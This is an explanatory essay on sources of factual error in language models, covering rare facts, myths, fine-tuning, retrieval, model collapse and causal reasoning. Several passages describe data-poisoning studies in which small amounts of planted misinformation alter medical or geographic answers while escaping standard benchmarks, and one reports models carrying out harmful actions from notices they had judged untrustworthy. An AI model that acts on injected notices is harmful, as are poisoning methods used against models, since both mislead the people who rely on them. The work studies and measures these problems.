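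Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves, since people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, but changed little on the others, which the model had answered badly from the start. This is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

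Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would solve the problem of poor accuracy on rare facts, because five separately collected corpora covered much the same facts. They extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy might require a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM has.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They tested storage by giving the model the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and asking it to continue the passage or answer a question about it. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without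 reasoning and 11–12% with it.

Rarity mainly affected recall. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, with page views as a measure of popularity, were:

| | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from reasoning | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

The order in which a text presents a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for most of the models, so those models had stored the link between the two names.

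Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from how they were defined. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, with about a hundred words of context, but it passed the recall test only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia is also among the texts developers are most likely to train on, so the 95–98% figure does not apply to local news, company records or specialist manuals. It does not apply to small models either. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. For the largest models, though, a wrong answer about a moderately obscure subject is no longer good evidence that the fact was missing from the training text.

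### Falsehoods that people repeat

Training text can also contain the wrong answer many times, as it does with popular myths. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. Their benchmark, TruthfulQA, contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. This would be expected if the models were imitating their training text, because a larger model fits that text more closely, including the myths.

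Those models had received little of the post-training that assistants now get. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that post-training improved its score considerably. Imitation therefore describes base models better than it describes finished assistants. Today a high score on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been online for five years. Filtering the training text may make this worse. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a study of open French and English models, found that automatic quality filters tend to give very high scores to leaked benchmark questions.

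In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied false text in prompts rather than in training data. They had three older models rate the credibility of news items and fact-checked false claims, all published since September 2024. On a seven-point scale, the models rated the false claims 2.1 to 2.4 points lower on average than the news items, so they could tell much of the false material from the true. But in a separate test with fake notices, five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy.

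In one respect, a model can more easily avoid repeating a well-known myth than a new or obscure falsehood, because many documents debunk the myth but there may be none that debunk the falsehood.

### Small amounts of false text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues added medical misinformation to The Pile, a widely used training corpus. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough to make a model produce more harmful medical statements. The altered models scored about as well as unaltered ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the harm. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

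The effect of a 0.001% dose is less surprising given how little text covers any one subject. If accurate text about a drug makes up 0.001% of a corpus, adding the same amount of false text would make half of the text about that drug false. Alber and colleagues found that names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms they counted in The Pile. The overall error rate of a corpus is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on the share of false text on the subject.

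Other benchmarks and direct questions about the altered fact can also miss such damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight open models on text that contained 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. They then tested the models in two ways.

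The direct test compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and false capitals. After false training, the false capital came out ahead in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The other test was a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of the cards, and a fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers. False training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. These are the results for four of the models:

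| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game, control | False capital picked in game, false training | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

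Some of the difference between the two tests comes from the design of the game. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. The false capital normally wins only if at least three of those four answers favour it. The direct test also considers only two candidates, so a score of 100% does not mean the model would always name the false capital in an open-ended answer.

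In the game, accuracy often fell by much more than the rate of false choices rose. Gemma 2 lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city. Misinformation can therefore cause errors that look unrelated to it.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested Qwen3.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Training on false text about capitals lowered its score by 4.39 points, but training on true text, the control, lowered it nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

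Further training on the true capitals did not always repair the damage. In one experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, fewer than the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Control models that had received the same correction won 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of one model. Models kept most of their accuracy in the game when the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

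They also used real misinformation from Facebook posts, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

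### Outdated and conflicting text

Outdated text was true when it was written, so a search for false documents will miss it unless the search checks each document against current facts. If 900 articles name a company's former chief executive and 100 name the current one, the outdated answer has far more support. Dates in the text can help the model tell the versions apart, but web pages often lack them. Mohsin and colleagues warn that a model may then mix facts from different periods.

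Conflicting text also leaves the model with several answers to the same question. If 70 documents give one date for a battle and 30 give another, a calibrated base model with no other evidence assigns the dates probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. Slightly rewording the question can then change the answer.

The hallucination rate can be lower than the share of false training examples, although Mohsin and colleagues treat that share as roughly a minimum. Suppose 70 of 100 documents give the correct date for an event and the other 30 give a wrong one. A model that always gives the more common date will always be right.

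### Junk text and the capacity for facts

Text can lower accuracy without containing anything false. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much information the models could later reproduce. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models reached a limit of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits. After only 100 exposures, models stored roughly half as much.

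The researchers then mixed useful biographies with junk, a huge number of random biographies that each appeared too rarely to be worth learning. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, the amount of useful knowledge a model stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of about 20, even though the model had seen the useful text as often as before. The model probably used much of its capacity to fit the junk. Junk that repeated the same few facts did little harm, because a model needs little capacity to store it.

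Allen-Zhu and Li undid much of the damage by putting a marker, such as a website's name, at the start of every useful document. The models learned to store more from those documents without being told which source was valuable. The experiments used artificial text and small models, so the factor of 20 is not an estimate for commercial systems. But they do show why removing useless pages can improve a model's knowledge even when no new facts are added.

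Developers have to decide what counts as useful text, and a filter can improve a model's writing without improving its answers. Godey and colleagues trained a classifier to select clear, coherent and accurate web pages, then used the selected text to train models with up to 24 billion parameters. A language model acting as judge preferred these models' writing to that of comparable models, but their benchmark scores were lower than those of most leading models of similar size.

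### A scaling law with a quality term

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for data quality:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Q is the quality of the text, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

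Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the quality by choosing up to half of the samples and swapping half of the tokens in each for random ones. Altering 25% of the samples gives a Q of 0.75. They ran a similar experiment on translation from English to German, and obtained these estimates:

| Task | β | γ | Loss of quality from 1 to 0.5 is equivalent to losing |
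|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting web text | 0.396 | 0.401 | About 50% of the data |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | About 38% of the data |

The last column follows from the formula, because D^β · Q^γ equals (D · Q^(γ/β))^β. For translation, effective data falls less than proportionally as quality falls, as Subramanyam and colleagues describe. For web text, the two exponents are almost equal, so an altered sample was worth about as much as no sample. With B at about 1,442 and E at about 3.44, the formula gives a loss of 3.83 for a billion clean tokens and 3.96 for a billion tokens at a quality of 0.5. The experiments used only one model size per task, so they did not test the term for model size, which comes from earlier work.

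The law predicts only prediction loss, which is not a measure of factual accuracy. Random tokens make text harder to predict but do not favour any particular falsehood. A false sentence such as "The capital of France is Berlin" differs from the truth by one word, so it barely affects the average loss over a large corpus. If it appears often enough, the model lowers its loss by learning it. The experiments on false capitals and medical misinformation both found specific damage that hardly showed up in broad measures, and average loss is an even broader measure.

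### Why new facts in post-training can cause errors

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model to teach it missing facts can make it worse at answering questions about what it already knows. The researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each of a large set of questions many times, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

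The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple equation described the pattern well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k is the share of the training examples that are known facts the model now answers correctly, and u is the same share for unknown facts. In a mixture with equal numbers of each, learning all the unknown facts raises u from 0 to 0.5, so accuracy should fall by about 4.2 points. It did, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after long training. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts.

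Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that when training rewards a model for answers it has no basis for, the model may learn to give unsupported answers in general. They found the same effect on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, which fits that explanation. Alternatively, new facts may compete with old ones for limited capacity, or learning a new fact may disturb similar stored facts.

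In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If the cause were a lack of capacity or a habit of answering without grounds, both kinds of name should do similar harm.

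They did not. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. Kaplan and colleagues then mixed pieces of code into the realistic names and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. The closer the model's internal representation of the invented names was to that of real cities, the more it forgot:

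| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces of code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece of code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation is that a model stores a fact by linking its representation of a name to an answer. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece strengthens the link to Greece for every name with a similar representation. If Milan's link to Greece becomes strong enough, the model places Milan there too.

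This is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting, but it does not rule out the habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered that question correctly, so their results would not show whether the model had also become more likely to guess about facts it had never learned.

The explanation leads to practical remedies. One is self-distillation, which penalises the model during training when its output probabilities drift from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. On ordinary trivia questions, this reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When the aim is only to teach a style of answering, developers can instead update just the attention layers, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. The model then learned the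 format but almost none of the new facts, and forgot little. With a more realistic set of instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a remedy that takes fewer resources, adding a small number of known facts late in training.

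## Whether a model can be more accurate than its training text

"Garbage in, garbage out" is an old programmers' rule: a program that receives bad data returns bad results. Applied to language models, it usually becomes an argument of this form:

1. A model learns facts only from its training text.
2. Training makes the model reproduce the distribution of that text.
3. So the model cannot be more accurate than the text.

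The argument is plausible because false and outdated training text makes models less accurate, but its conclusion is ambiguous. Being "more accurate than its training text" could mean that a model is more accurate than the average document, that it is more accurate than the best author, or that it gets something right that no document states.

The first premise is close to true of a base model working alone, which has no source of facts other than its training text. But the model can combine statements from that text. For instance, if the text gives one twin's birthday, the model may get the other's right even though no page states it.

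The second premise describes what the pretraining loss rewards, but the distribution a model learns depends on the context. Suppose medical journals supply 20% of the text about a disease and are right 90% of the time, while forums supply the rest and are right 40% of the time. The text as a whole is right half the time. A model that continues a passage written like a journal article should still be right about 90% of the time, and post-training can make that style the default. This makes the model as accurate as its better sources, but not more accurate than them.

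### Choosing the likeliest answer

The program that picks the tokens does not have to sample from the model's probabilities. Suppose the training text gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. A calibrated base model learns those probabilities, so sampling from it gives the right answer 40% of the time, while always choosing the likeliest answer gives the right one every time. But if the wrong answers were all the same, that answer would have 60% of the probability, and a program that always chose the likeliest answer would choose it every time.

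| How the program picks | Right answers if the wrong sources differ | Right answers if the wrong sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Sampling, T = 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% |

Within each column, the model and its training text stay the same, and only the method of picking changes.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely answer. If the right answer has a 40% probability split equally among three wordings, each wording has about 13%, and greedy decoding can instead choose a wrong answer that has only one wording and a 20% probability. Sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning as semantic entropy does, and taking the largest group avoids this problem.

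### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can beat every one of its sources. They imagine k experts who each answer an equal share of the questions, where expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average over the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

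A model that samples from this average gets the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. The garbage-in argument is therefore correct for plain sampling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can beat the best expert at low enough temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would do so.

For example, suppose a physicist, a historian and a lawyer answer four-option multiple-choice questions, split equally among their fields. Each is always right in their own field and guesses at random elsewhere, so each is right half the time. On a physics question, averaging their answers gives the right answer a probability of (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½ and each wrong answer a probability of (¼ + ¼)/3 = ⅙. The most likely answer is always right, although two of the three people are guessing on any given question.

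The proof for plain sampling assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often, but real authors write more about what they know. If the physicist wrote all the physics text, the historian all the history and the lawyer all the law, even plain sampling would be right every time.

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from Lichess, a chess website. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to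 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players blunder in different ways, so that no single blunder is as common as the better move.

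The model limited to 1500 did not beat its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's training data had too little variety. In positions common enough to measure, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose, so stronger players may share more of their mistakes. Three rating limits are too few to establish this, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique.

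The experiment is good evidence that a model can be more accurate than any one of its sources, but not that it can find what none of them could, a conclusion Zhang, Zhu and colleagues disclaim. The gain in accuracy depends on averaging over many similar cases. If a birthday appears once in the training text and the date is wrong, there are no other examples to correct it.

### Scattered and coherent errors

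Pretraining might also favour correct answers, even before anyone lowers the temperature. Correct answers in mathematics follow rules that a model can learn, whereas careless errors do not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule.

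The measure was the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%. Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which overstates any preference for correct answers. For example, if a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and spreads the rest evenly over twelve possible errors, each error gets about 4%. The correct answer is then far more probable than any single error, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

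At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with a consistent false rule. The second figure is slightly below 50% because the false answers were shorter, and shorter strings usually get more probability. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this text, partly because they gave much of their probability to strings that had never appeared. For random errors, comparing the correct answer only with the error in the text would have given 77.6%.

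Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models and a third kind of error, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer. The models could therefore learn to predict the error.

| Wrong answers in the text | Correct share, 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
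| Predictable from a digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

The last row may reflect lower confidence rather than a preference for the error the models had learned. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more likely than the particular wrong answer that the rule selected, but it lost probability to other errors of the same kind.

Random errors therefore had a modest effect, which persisted when they outnumbered correct answers. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct answer made up 20% of the solutions in the text, and a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 36.1% of the probability. Consistent errors had the opposite effect. The model ranked the false answer higher in 72% of comparisons when consistent errors made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. This matches the worked example, where lowering the temperature helps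 if the wrong sources give different answers and does harm if they give the same one.

Random errors helped greedy decoding in two ways, because they were spread over many different wrong answers and because the model gave the correct answer a little extra probability. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, and 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule.

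Krestnikov originally argued that models favour truth because it takes less information to describe, but withdrew the evidence for this in the revised paper. When a false rule was made more complicated, so that it required storing 64 numbers instead of one, the correct answer's share did not rise. The simplest of those rules also lost some probability to the correct answer even though it was perfectly consistent, an exception Krestnikov cannot explain. The experiments used artificial text and small models, so the percentages do not apply to commercial systems.

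Outside mathematics, independent typing errors resemble the random errors, while popular myths, copied mistakes and deliberate misinformation resemble the consistent ones because many documents repeat the same false statement. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

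### Calculation and checking

Voting can only choose among answers that the training text makes likely, while a calculator can give the right answer even if every document is wrong. If most pages in a corpus give 17 × 23 as 381, choosing the most likely answer repeats the error, but a calculator returns 391.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the same advantage during training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one correct solution (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), and a checking program can pick that solution out. Training then makes similar solutions more likely. The amount a model can learn from one check depends on how uncertain the result was. Here it averages

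−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

If the model never solves the problem, every answer fails the check and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. Checking therefore works best when the model has already learned enough from the text to succeed occasionally.

In mathematics, the answer follows from the question, and the model has to work it out. A long enough chain of correct steps can reach a result that no author has written down, or one that most authors believe to be false. The checker prevents a single bad step from spoiling the chain. But checkers are limited, because software tests cover only some inputs and a proof checker can confirm a formal statement that does not express what its writer intended.

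The best example so far of AI overturning a belief common in its field concerns 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and groups of up to three conditions, each requiring one variable to have a particular value. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies at least one condition in every group. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists faster algorithms, including one that takes about 1.308ⁿ steps, and records the general belief that every algorithm must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the more precise claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Many results in computer science relied on it.

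The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had found an algorithm that refutes it. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time on his blog as roughly exp(n/√log n). Dividing that exponent by n leaves 1/√log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed c > 0, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the news in "The Exponential Time Refutation", and Cook (2026) explained it to readers outside the field in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

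The majority view in earlier documents would have given the wrong answer. But those documents also contained true statements about logic and algorithms, from which the refutation could follow, alongside a mistaken belief about what those statements implied. Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" also remain true, though with the hypothesis refuted they no longer show that any problem is hard.

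OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still below exponential. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the discovery changes the theory but does not speed up any actual calculation.

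The same method cannot recover a forgotten poet's birthday, because the date does not follow from anything else the model has learned. Checking guesses is also slow. Checking one guess among 365 equally likely dates yields about 0.03 bits of information on average, and whoever runs the check needs the birth record anyway. Case citations have the same problem, because legal reasoning may show what a court should have decided, but not the volume and page where a publisher printed the decision. Rewarding a model for citations that appear in a database could teach it to invent fewer of them, but the right ones would still have to come from the database.

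### Looking the answer up

Retrieval gives the model documents when it answers, so its training text no longer limits its accuracy. This works very well on short factual questions. With web search, GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly (cited in Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HalluHard*, 2026). About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers contain mistakes, so little room for improvement remains.

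Retrieval also helps with longer answers about people who appear widely online. On FActScore, which checks the claims in generated biographies, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports false-claim rates of 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates of 1.0% to 5.7% for five of them.

The garbage-in argument still applies to the documents the search returns. The system must find a relevant document, the document must be right, and the model must report it faithfully. If these conditions hold independently 95%, 97% and 95% of the time, all three hold in only about 88% of cases.

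Legal research was an early test, since lawyers had already submitted invented cases to courts. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues examined tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. These products date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current ones, but the study showed that an answer can cite a real source and still be wrong.

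Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study and added questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. Except in programming, a judging system opens the sources, including PDF files, and checks up to five claims per reply. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and one invention makes the whole reply count. The rates below are therefore shares of claims in the first three columns and shares of replies in the fourth:

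| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average for both models, but not every score. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on programming.

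On the research questions, search reduced bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but they remained far more common than bad references. Finding a paper's title is easier than reporting its details. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files directly from the links they found, although many papers exist mainly in that form. Some of the remaining errors may come from search tools that returned too little text.

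These rates can include true claims, because a claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong page for it. The benchmark also selects hard questions, and half of its research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table. The comparison between each model with and without search is more useful than the absolute figures.

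Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model and subject. In programming, later replies contained fewer fabrications, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often on art and research questions about invented works than on those about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too little to make it reliable. In Anthropic's experiment with familiar names, partial recognition similarly made the model less likely to decline to answer. A system that searches only when it appears unsure may therefore miss the questions where a search would help most.

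### Training on model output

Search engines and training corpora both draw on the web, where models now write some of the text. If later models learn from the output of earlier ones, their errors could build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output, and quality fell from one generation to the next. In their account, rare content disappears first, and later the output becomes narrow and little like the original text.

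Rare facts can disappear even if every model reproduces its training text perfectly. Suppose a corpus contains N statements, one of which gives a poet's birthday, and the next corpus consists of N random draws from a model trained on the first. The chance that no draw includes the birthday is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 37%

Once the fact is gone, no later generation can recover it. By the same calculation, the chance that it has vanished is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact that appears thousands of times is almost certain to survive ten generations. The first facts to be lost are therefore those that appear once, on which models already make the most errors.

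This calculation replaces the whole corpus in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if developers keep the original data and add model output to it. They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If training on one generation's output adds an error of e, replacing the data each time adds ne after n generations. If the data accumulate, the additions shrink, and their total is at most

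e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)e ≈ 1.64e

Experiments with small language models gave broadly the same result. Performance worsened when new output replaced the old data, but not when it was added to them. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the damage much smaller.

Keeping the original text protects against collapse in the strict sense, because the poet's birthday never leaves the corpus. It does not prevent ordinary damage from false text. If models publish a thousand pages with the wrong birthday, the one correct page remains but is outnumbered. The wrong pages may also give the same date, since many could come from the same model, and neither pretraining nor a vote removes consistent errors.

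Low temperatures make this worse. In the earlier example, a model that always chose the most likely answer would produce a new corpus in which every document gave the same answer. That answer would be right if the original errors had differed from one another, and wrong if they had agreed. The new corpus would contain no evidence of the original disagreement for later models to learn from.

Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems also trains a model on its own output, but a checker removes most of the wrong solutions before the model learns from them. Most model-written prose on the web does not go through such a check.

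## Statistical association and causation, and what text can teach about each

According to the third common explanation, language models are unreliable because they learn which things go together but not which things cause others. The distinction matters most when someone is deciding what to do, because acting can change the pattern the data describe.

A well-known medical example, analysed in *Causal Confirmation Measures* among many other places, compares two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B was less invasive. The success rates were:

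| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

B did better overall, but A did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors gave A to 77% of the patients with large stones and only 24% of those with small stones, and large stones are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. It also made more difference than the treatment. As *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out, success rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but only 5 between the two treatments.

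A fairer comparison asks what would happen if all 700 patients received the same treatment. Of these patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the expected success rates are:

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two overall figures, making A the better choice. But it assumes that stone size influenced the choice of treatment and not the other way round, which the table does not show. Suppose the first two rows instead showed patients with low and high inflammation a week after treatment, and that the two groups of patients were alike beforehand. B would then have left 270 of its 350 patients with low inflammation, compared with 87 for A. That would be part of B's benefit, so adjusting for it would be a mistake and B would be the better choice, even though the numbers are the same.

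### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give them formal definitions:

- **Association**, written P(y | x), is about what people see. How often did treatment succeed among the patients who received B?
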